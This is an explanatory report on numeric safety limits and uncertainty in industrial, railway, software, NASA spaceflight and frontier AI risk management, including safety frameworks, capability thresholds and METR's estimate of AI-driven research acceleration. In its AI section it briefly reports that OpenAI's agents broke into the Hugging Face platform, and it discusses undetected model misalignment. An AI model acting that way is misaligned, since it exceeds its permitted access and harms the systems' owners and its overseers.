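IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, but its 90% rule can also be applied to the plant in the running example, which has a target of 10⁻⁴ a year. The plant fails the test because its 90th percentile is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. It would pass if the operator made it safer, so that the median fell from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ with the same error factor, or if research reduced the error factor from 10 to about 4.7 with the same median.

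Few companies have the data to use Route 2H. Lundteigen reports that there is no agreed minimum amount of data, but that the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours of operation in at least ten applications. With 1,000 units in use, this would take 3.4 years. The manufacturer would also depend on its customers to record failures properly, and a hardware or software upgrade could make the earlier data invalid.

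### Hazard rates on the railways

European rail standards adopted the four integrity levels but express the requirement as a "tolerable hazard rate", the highest hourly rate at which a function may fail dangerously. EN 50126 describes how a railway derives these rates from the risk it will tolerate, and EN 50129 covers how the supplier of an electronic signalling system shows that the system meets them. A rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour corresponds to SIL 4.

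The European Union set common design targets in 2015, when it amended its railway risk assessment regulation. If the failure of a technical system could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, the same as in aviation. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷. A company that meets the relevant target doesn't have to reduce the risk from that failure any further. The targets are for electrical and electronic systems, and the regulation forbids using them for purely mechanical systems or as overall targets for a railway.

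The regulation requires the company to demonstrate these frequencies but doesn't specify a confidence level. The tolerable hazard rate is also just a maximum, without an equivalent of IEC 61508's 90% rule.

Suppose a signalling computer has two channels that compare their results, and that it stops trains safely within an hour of any disagreement. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Either can fail first, and a hazard arises only if the other fails in the same way before the system reacts, so the hazard rate is

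2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 1 hour = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is a fifth of the design target. If local conditions triple the true failure rate of both channels, which the 61508 Association considers not unusual, the hazard rate rises ninefold to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ and exceeds the target, but a supplier who used the average failure rate would not notice.

Even a 99% confidence bound on the failure rate would not ensure that the system met its target if the channels shared a weakness. If 1% of failures disabled both channels at once, they would add 10⁻⁷ per hour to the system's failure rate, 100 times the design target. The 1% would probably come from a checklist or engineering judgement, so the chi-squared method could not give a confidence bound for it.

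### Design errors

The calculations so far cover random hardware failures, which occur as parts age or break, but not systematic faults, which people introduce when they specify, design, install or maintain a system. IEC 61508 doesn't require companies to quantify systematic faults. Like aviation's development assurance, it prescribes working methods that become more demanding at higher SILs. For example, project management with organisational rules for development and testing is mandatory at every level, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4.

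Nobody has shown that a team following the SIL 4 methods will produce software that fails less than once in 100 million hours. Experience with hardware suggests that the methods miss many faults. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association cites a 2015 SINTEF review of about 12,000 maintenance reports, which found that systematic failures were much more frequent than designers had predicted.

In principle, engineers can measure the reliability of software the same way they measure that of a valve. A software fault causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, and because these arrive unpredictably in real use, the failures look random. If the test inputs are statistically similar to those in service, the chi-squared bound applies. But to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, the software would have to run for 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340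 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel. Strictly speaking, testing would have to start again after any change to the software.

### Two critiques from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument against claims of extreme software reliability. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, started from an assessor with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for t hours without failing. On a flat prior, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

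t / (t + s).

The probability of surviving a second period as long as the first is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and provide very little evidence about the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini examined other kinds of evidence, including the quality of the development process, experience with similar products and the trend in failures as programmers fix faults. They concluded that none of it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

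Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a popular workaround, which was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. This relies on the versions failing independently, so that two versions that each fail on 1 flight in 100,000 would both fail on only 1 flight in 10 billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli argued that to establish independence at the required level, testers would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they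 already could not measure.

Ordinary service eventually provides the hours that testing cannot, but only after passengers have borne the risk. If an aircraft type has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of such failures is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still 30 times the aviation limit. This record is also weak evidence about the next aircraft, because its software will be different.

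Engineers can also design systems so that no single program has to be that reliable. If a nuclear plant's protection software must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure for 95% confidence, which is expensive but possible. A simpler backup system, built on different technology, can provide the rest of the risk reduction, though the designers again have to argue that the two will not fail together.

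### Conservative Bayesian inference

Later research has tried to use an assessor's prior knowledge without exaggerating it. A Bayesian calculation normally requires the assessor to supply a complete prior distribution, most of which would be guesswork. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) let the assessor state only the few beliefs they can defend. They then calculate the result for the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs.

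The results can be sobering. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of the probability belongs to a system that always fails, and the mean probability of failure is

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101,

or about 1 in 100. A target that the system meets with 99% confidence can thus be a hundred times lower than the mean that the same beliefs support.

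The method is more encouraging when the assessor believes that a program may contain no relevant faults at all. This is plausible for a short program that its designers have checked mathematically. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) worked out the consequences in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*. If the assessor gives this a probability of 90% before the program enters service, and it then runs for some period without failing, the chance of surviving a further period is at least:

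| Length of the further period | Flat prior | 90% belief in no faults, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 50% | 97% |
| Ten times the first | 9% | 93% |
| Without limit | 0% | 90% |

The last figure is close to what the aviation limit is meant to achieve. In the example fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour had a 91% chance of never occurring in the fleet's lifetime. An assessor with good grounds for being 90% confident that the software is fault-free could offer almost the same assurance without a billion hours of testing. But if a failure does occur, a rate of 10⁻⁹ makes a second one in the fleet very unlikely, whereas a software fault could cause repeated accidents until somebody finds it.

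The conclusion then depends on the 90% figure. Failure-free testing can raise it a little, but most of it has to come from judgements about the design and the people who checked it. A company seeking approval has an obvious reason to overestimate the figure, and the regulator has no failure record to check it against. Assessors could calibrate their judgement by tracking many similar programs and counting how many turned out to have faults, but 90% would only be believable for programs that resemble those.

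## Mean loss-of-crew probability in NASA crewed spaceflight after the Shuttle

NASA limits the mean probability of losing the crew on a mission. The agency calculates this mean with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but analysts later estimated that the Shuttle's early risk was several times what a PRA would have predicted at the time. They have therefore proposed reserving part of each limit for accidents that the PRA omits or underestimates.

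### A threshold, a goal and a mean

NASA sets two numbers, a safety threshold and a safety goal. The threshold is the highest risk that NASA will tolerate when a new spacecraft enters service, and the agency uses it in deciding whether to acquire one. The goal is a lower risk that the spacecraft should reach after repeated flights. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that the risk of a new design is typically too high for long-term use, but that a programme can reduce it greatly by learning from its flights. NASA requires a programme to keep improving safety until it meets the goal, but does not specify how fast. The spacecraft must also be "as safe as reasonably practicable", a duty similar to Britain's ALARP.

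A 2011 decision memorandum for NASA's Administrator specifies the mean probability of loss of crew as the measure for the thresholds and goals that apply to carrying crews to the International Space Station. The mean is calculated with PRA methods like those NASA had used for the Shuttle and the station. Unlike the FAA and HSE, NASA therefore states which statistic it uses to judge compliance.

Analysts calculate the mean by assigning a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as a valve's failure rate. They then propagate these distributions through the model, for example by Monte Carlo simulation, and average the results.

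Suppose a crew dies on ascent only if the rocket fails and the escape system then also fails. If the mean probabilities are 1 in 150 and 15%, and the uncertainties are independent, the mean risk is

1/150 × 0.15 = 1 in 1,000.

If both estimates are lognormal with an error factor of 3, the mean loss-of-crew probability is at the 68th percentile. A vehicle that just meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 then has a 32% chance of being more dangerous than the limit allows, even if the model is complete.

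### The Shuttle in hindsight

The Shuttle's crews died in two accidents in 135 flights. In 1986, hot gas escaped past a seal in one of Challenger's solid rocket boosters. In 2003, Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam insulation had damaged its wing during launch. Before and after these accidents, analysts produced very different estimates of the risk:

| Estimate | Risk of losing the crew on one flight |
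|---|---|
| Engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Analysis with more use of data, 1983 | 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |
| Hindsight estimate for the first flight, 2011 | 1 in 12 |

Teri Hamlin and colleagues produced the last figure by using the most recent PRA, which included the lessons of both accidents, to estimate the risk of each earlier launch. Changes after the Challenger accident reduced the risk by about 40%. In 1998 NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, and more debris unexpectedly began to hit the Shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80%. The unpublished analysis gave the most optimistic of the PRA results that same year.

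The hindsight figure of 1 in 12 per flight may be too high. The Shuttle completed 24 flights without losing a crew before the Challenger accident, and at that level of risk it had only a 12% chance of doing so.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* and a longer version of the paper, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimated the risk that a careful analyst could have calculated without knowing about the accidents. They took Hamlin's list of accident scenarios and replaced the hindsight probabilities for solid rocket motor failure and debris strikes on ascent with the much lower values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme. This reduced the estimated risk of the first flight from 8.3% to about 2%.

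They then made the same comparison for later flights and found that just before flight 25, Challenger's last, the hindsight risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have predicted. Before flight 87 it was about three times. NASA knew before the accidents that the seals could fail in cold weather and that foam could damage the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the agency underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and it had not properly validated its models.

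### Rockets, reactors and a small sample

Benjamin and colleagues looked for similar ratios elsewhere:

| System | Total early risk divided by known risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 | PRA with and without hindsight |
| Shuttle, before flight 87 | About 3 | PRA with and without hindsight |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 | Failure record |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 | Failure record |
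| Delta rocket | About 1 | Failure record |
| Commercial nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Core-melt accidents compared with a 1975 prediction |

Rockets have failed often enough to provide useful statistics. Among the rocket families that Benjamin and colleagues studied, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. Atlas had ten failures in its first 19 flights. Delta did much better because its designers had started from Thor, an earlier rocket, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

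However, the early rockets had no PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from how the failure rate fell over time. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly different initial rates. The records show that new rockets fail more often than mature ones, but not how much of the difference a PRA would have missed.

In a 1975 study, the US government predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which gives the upper figure of 10 times the prediction.

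Three accidents are a small sample. The chi-squared method gives a 90% confidence interval for the core-melt rate of about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 1,900, or roughly one to ten times the predicted rate. In addition, the study was about American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Benjamin and colleagues note of Fukushima that a single accident doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because extremely rare events can still happen.

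The Shuttle evidence is even more limited. Two losses in 135 flights give a 90% confidence interval of 1 in 380 to 1 in 21 for the average risk. The factors of 5 and 3 also compare one model result with another, since nobody measured the "actual" risk before a particular flight. Benjamin and colleagues chose scenarios to adjust because they had caused accidents, which tends to exaggerate how badly a model underrated their risk. On the other hand, hindsight reveals only dangers that have caused an accident or that somebody has noticed. There is good evidence that PRA understates the risk of new, complex systems, but not that the right factor is five rather than three or eight.

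### The safety performance margin

Engineers routinely keep reserves of mass, money and time because early estimates tend to be optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues cite four large NASA projects whose costs rose to between 3 and 4.6 times the original estimate. NASA's policies did not require a similar reserve for calculated risk. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, objected in its report for 2014, warning that the actual risk of the Orion capsule and its rocket, the Space Launch System, could be significantly higher than the calculated risk. It called for "a healthy margin" below the threshold.

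Dezfuli and colleagues call this reserve a safety performance margin. They treat the threshold as a limit on the total risk and subtract an allowance for unknown and underappreciated accidents. The remainder is the limit for the modelled risk. If the total risk is K times the modelled risk, then

limit on modelled risk = threshold / K.

A threshold of 1 in 270 is equal to 5 in 1,350, so with K = 5 the modelled risk must not exceed 1 in 1,350. The margin is the remaining 4 in 1,350, or about 1 in 340.

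Benjamin and colleagues suggest values for K according to the technology and how the organisation is run. The last column applies them to a threshold of 1 in 270:

| Conditions | K | Limit on modelled risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 1 | 1 in 270 |
| New system, little time pressure, familiar technology, safety before cost and schedule | About 2 | 1 in 540 |
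| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety before cost and schedule | About 3 | 1 in 810 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 5 | 1 in 1,350 |
| New technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety a much lower priority | Up to 10 | 1 in 2,700 |

These are guidelines, and not all of them match the data. The paper cites Delta as the basis for K = 2, but its own analysis of Delta gives a ratio of about 1.

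The running example would fail with this margin. Its mean of 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year is below the target of 10⁻⁴, but K = 5 requires a modelled risk below 2 × 10⁻⁵, and even the median of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is above that. The plant passes only if K is 1.25 or less, which might be reasonable for a mature design but not for a new one.

A plant can also meet the target at a high percentile but miss it once a margin is applied. With an error factor of 3 instead of 10, the same plant has a 95th percentile of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target. Its mean is 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying that by K = 5 gives an estimated total of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly twice the target. The results differ because the 95th percentile reflects only the accidents in the model, while the margin is based on how earlier models of similar systems performed.

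Dezfuli and colleagues would require the company to show that its modelled risk is below the reduced limit, and the NASA programme that buys the service to justify the size of the margin. This prevents the company from choosing its own K. But the programme would have to judge its own time pressure and priorities, and few managers are likely to report that they put schedule before safety.

Another weakness of a fixed ratio is that a company can lower its modelled risk without affecting the rest of the risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that safety improvements often protect against more than one danger. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit, which could reveal damage from space debris as well as from foam. They accept that this argument does not hold for narrow fixes.

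Suppose a spacecraft has a modelled risk of 1 in 675 and an unmodelled risk four times as high. The company makes a narrow fix that halves the modelled risk to 1 in 1,350, so the spacecraft now meets the reduced limit. The unmodelled risk has not changed, and the total is

1/1,350 + 4/675 = 1 in 150,

well above the threshold of 1 in 270.

The margin is meant to shrink as flights reveal unexpected problems and engineers fix them. In the records that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights. A cargo rocket might reach that number quickly, but a crewed spacecraft that flies twice a year would take 20 years.

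### Limits for commercial crew

NASA applied the mean to private companies when it decided to buy flights to the space station. In its certification requirements, NASA (2010) set these limits for a 210-day station mission:

| Part of the mission | Highest mean probability of loss of crew |
|---|---|
| Ascent | 1 in 1,000 |
| Entry | 1 in 1,000 |
| Whole mission | 1 in 270 |

The limits for ascent and entry add up to 1 in 500, a level NASA expected to be about ten times safer than the Shuttle for those phases. That leaves about 1 in 590 for the rest of the mission, when small meteoroids and orbital debris are among the main dangers. By 2016 the limit for the whole mission was 1 in 200, while the ascent limit was still 1 in 1,000. If the entry limit was also unchanged, the allowance for the rest of the mission had risen by about three-quarters, to 1 in 333.

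Without a safety performance margin, these limits provide less protection than they appear to. If K is 5, a spacecraft with a modelled risk of exactly 1 in 270 would have a total risk of 1 in 54, which is worse than the Shuttle's career record of 1 in 68.

In addition to limiting the mean loss-of-crew probability, NASA required companies to design their vehicles to tolerate failures that would otherwise be catastrophic, with exceptions for items such as the main structure. A company could count an escape system when calculating the risk to the crew, but not when showing failure tolerance, so a good escape system could not make up for a rocket that would explode after one fault. The certification package also had to include the uncertainty in the loss-of-crew estimate, with supporting evidence, although the limits applied only to the mean.

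### The probability that Falcon 9 was safe enough

*A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) estimates the probability that the true ascent risk of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would meet the 1 in 1,000 limit, using the rocket's flight record instead of a PRA. Falcon 9 had flown successfully 18 times before it failed on its 19th flight, in 2015, when a strut inside a propellant tank apparently broke at about a fifth of its rated load.

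They assumed that the probability of failure on flight T follows

failure probability = α × T^(−β),

where α is the probability of failure on the first flight and β describes how quickly the rocket improves. If α is 20% and β is 0.45, for example, the probability falls to about 5% by flight 20. The analysts treated every value of α from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. For β they allowed anything from −0.5, which means the rocket gets worse, to 1, with 0.45 the most likely because other rockets had improved at about that rate. They then updated both distributions with the 19 flights.

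If the escape system works 85% of the time, the rocket itself must succeed on about 99.3% of flights to meet the ascent limit. The results fell well short:

| Flight | Mean reliability | Probability that reliability is at least 99.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20th (the next one) | 93.8% | 3% |
| 40th | 95% | 6% |

Even if every later flight succeeded, the mean would not reach 99.3% until flight 129, partly because 19 flights provide little evidence about reliability. By the rule of three from the previous section, a rocket would need about 450 flights without a failure to demonstrate 99.3% reliability with 95% confidence.

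Everett and Dezfuli stress that their analysis could not determine whether SpaceX would formally comply, because NASA judges compliance by the mean from a PRA. But they consider such a result "scant evidence" that the actual risk equals the calculated one. The rocket could therefore comply based on its PRA even if its flight record implied a 3% probability that it was safe enough.

The forecast was too pessimistic. Falcon 9 has since flown several hundred times with very few failures, and in 2020 NASA certified the Crew Dragon capsule it carries. It is harsh to start by treating a 90% chance of failure on the first flight as no less plausible than a 10% chance, but Everett and Dezfuli reached the same conclusion with other assumptions. Their method would have given NASA a reason to wait for more flights, but not to reject the rocket. It also produces a number that rises as successful flights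 accumulate, whereas a PRA result may not change.

### Newer standards, Starliner and Artemis

NASA's newer documents keep the numeric limits but require more than meeting them. A technical standard for crewed spacecraft (NASA, 2023) requires a system to meet its probabilistic criteria "with a specified degree of certainty". The standard gives no percentage and leaves the degree of certainty to each system's requirements. Under the standard, a calculated risk cannot by itself establish that a system is safe.

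Bayt (2024), in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*, sets out NASA's rules for systems that will work alongside Orion on missions beyond low Earth orbit. Programmes must notify the Administrator if their mean risk exceeds a "safety reporting threshold". According to the document, using the mean specifies the required degree of certainty, but this is only loosely true because the mean does not fix a level of confidence. In the ascent example, the chance that the true risk exceeds the mean would fall from 32% to 16% if both error factors were raised from 3 to 10.

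The same rules allow NASA to set a confidence limit for some hardware, especially a part whose failure alone could kill the crew. Engineers can test such a part many times. If NASA required 99% reliability with 90% confidence, for example, 230 tests without a failure would meet the requirement. No programme could fly a complete lunar mission 230 times before carrying a crew, so NASA has to use the mean loss-of-crew probability from a model for the mission as a whole.

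NASA's (2025) guidance on safety and mission success describes a further shift from complying with prescribed rules to making a case that a project has met its safety objectives. Companies get more freedom in how they design and test a spacecraft, but NASA depends more on the judgement of the people who review the case.

That judgement failed recently with Boeing's Starliner. On its first crewed flight in 2024, the spacecraft could no longer fully control its movement near the station. NASA did not declare a mishap at the time, even though the cost was a hundred times the threshold for its most serious category, Type A. NASA's Administrator said in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision and that the Commercial Crew Program had initially investigated itself. After an independent investigation, he designated the flight a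 Type A mishap. He also said that advocacy for the programme had put the crew at risk in ways that decision-makers did not fully understand at the time.

The safety performance margin is meant to cover this kind of risk. But if managers decide what counts as a mishap, they can also keep evidence out of the record that NASA would use to set the margin. An independent body would be better placed than the programme to choose K.

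The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel raised similar concerns about Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, in its February 2026 report. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026), the panel acknowledged progress in preparing Artemis II but warned about staff losses, unstable budgets and the growing complexity of human spaceflight. Benjamin and colleagues list complexity and budget pressure among the causes of unmodelled risk, so both would justify a larger K for Artemis even if the mean from its PRA stayed the same.

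## Thresholds for frontier AI since 2023

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, decide when to add safeguards by testing what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none had stated what probability of a catastrophe it would accept. Without such a number, there is no target to compare with a mean or percentile of the estimated risk.

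Anthropic published the first of these policies, now usually called frontier safety frameworks, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Sixteen developers signed frontier AI safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and most of them have since published a framework.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is an example, and it does not depend on the probability of an attack. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them on many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI therefore had to add safeguards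 before releasing it. The company had earlier said only that Astra might reach this level, but changed its assessment after more evaluations.

Developers prefer thresholds based on a model's abilities because they can test those abilities before release. The probability of a catastrophe depends on things they can't test, such as how many people will try to misuse the model and how well their targets are defended. Developers also have no accident record like the one aviation regulators started from.

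The drawback is that the same level of ability can lead to very different levels of risk. Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year try to shut down a regional power grid, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The risk of a shutdown is then 0.2% a year. If a new model raises each group's chance to 1 in 20,000, the risk rises to 1%. If the same model also makes such attacks cheap enough to attract another 800 groups, the risk is about 5%, although the model's abilities are the same as when the risk was 1%.

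A developer could allow for this by tracking changes outside the company. Stelling and colleagues scored 10 of the 12 companies at 10% or less on such tracking. They also point out that a developer without an explicit limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see that level.

### Proposals for a numeric limit

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for numeric limits on risk, such as a limit on how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They considered such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They saw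 regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to connect the two kinds of threshold. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can be a limit on the probability of a described scenario. The paper gives the example of a "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that limit, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be 65%.

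The developer then translates the tolerance into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, approximates how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as how often users get around the safeguards, approximates how well the developer controls it. Once any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator are fixed, the third follows. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't provide the necessary control, it has to pause development.

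Campos and colleagues don't specify which statistic of the estimated risk must be below 1%. If an analyst's distribution has a median of 0.4% a year and an error factor of 10, the median meets the limit, but the mean (1.07%) and the 95th percentile (4%) exceed it. There is about a one-in-four chance that the true risk is above the limit.

They do ask for caution about one input, a model's capabilities, for which evaluators should produce upper-bound estimates. Like HSE's cautious best estimates, this leaves the overall level of confidence unclear. Producing such estimates may also be impossible. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, by showing what it can do, but not an upper bound. When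 a model fails a test, it may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method.

Another gap is how the limit applies across developers. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, but they want each developer to set its own tolerance where there is no regulation. If ten developers each keep to a 1% annual risk and their risks are independent, the total annual risk is 9.6%.

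Campos and colleagues cite one catastrophe per billion flight hours as the FAA's acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but that figure is the limit for each failure condition, and the total allowed across all of them is higher. Their own proposal includes a risk "budget" that a developer divides among a model's capabilities, but nobody has yet divided such a budget among developers.

### What the frameworks contain

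Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 frameworks would have scored 54% overall and 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the weakest area.

The operative words of five of the frameworks show where numbers appear:

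| Developer | Words describing the risk to avoid or accept | Number attached to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 version | Measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | None |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Size of harm only |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "heightened risk of severe harm" | None |
| Meta | A model that "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | None |
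| xAI | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | Size of harm only |

OpenAI and xAI specify how severe an outcome must be, but not how probable it may be. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set any criterion for acceptable risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, because it considered its thresholds exploratory. No company scored above 10% for quantifying how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for example by limiting how often users may get around them.

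Some capability thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".

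Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. But if five developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 20%, which each considers small, a risk of 1% a year becomes 2.5%. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends the relative approach on the grounds that a fixed threshold could penalise a careful company if its competitors went ahead regardless.

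Most of the assessors work for SaferAI, the organisation behind the 2025 proposal, so the scores partly measure whether companies had adopted their colleagues' ideas. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and call their criteria aspirational. They assessed whether companies had published commitments, not how good those commitments were or what the companies do in practice. But however the criteria are weighted, there is still no accepted probability.

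Developers have changed their policies since then. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. At each stage of development and release, it judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access.

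Anthropic also states likelihoods in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70% would put the remaining risk at no more than 0.3%. Another reader could take them to mean 10% and 55% and put it at up to 4.5%, or 15 times as much.

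### Anthropic and the doubled pace of progress

In November 2026 Anthropic had to apply a numeric capability threshold to an uncertain estimate. The threshold, set in the company's policy, is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

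METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval includes the threshold, so the compliance statistic matters. If 1.9 is the median, and each side of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

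| Statistic | Rate of progress compared with before | Threshold of 2 met? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.9 | No |
| Mean | 2.0 | Borderline |
| 90th percentile | 2.4 | Yes |

The probability that the true figure is above 2 is about 40%. Reaching the threshold here requires the developer to be more careful, so using a high percentile is the cautious choice, as it is when a regulator compares a risk estimate with a limit.

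The choice of what to measure makes more difference than the choice of statistic. The index covers acceleration from all causes. METR attributed most of it to AI, so AI alone might account for as little as a 1.45-fold increase. But staff who used the most capable internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate on the index from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the choice of data can matter as much as the confidence level, as it did with SINTEF's smoke detectors.

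METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and thezvi complains that its redactions included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration.

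Days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the doubling threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its general pace of progress, not on measurements of current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the statement to investors was about the direction of the company's research and the earlier one was about a single model.

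Anthropic in effect added a margin for uncertainty by counting models it expected to build. This was a cautious decision, but the company made it case by case. A developer less willing to accept the consequences could have used the same estimate of 1.9 to argue that it was still below the threshold.

### European and American law

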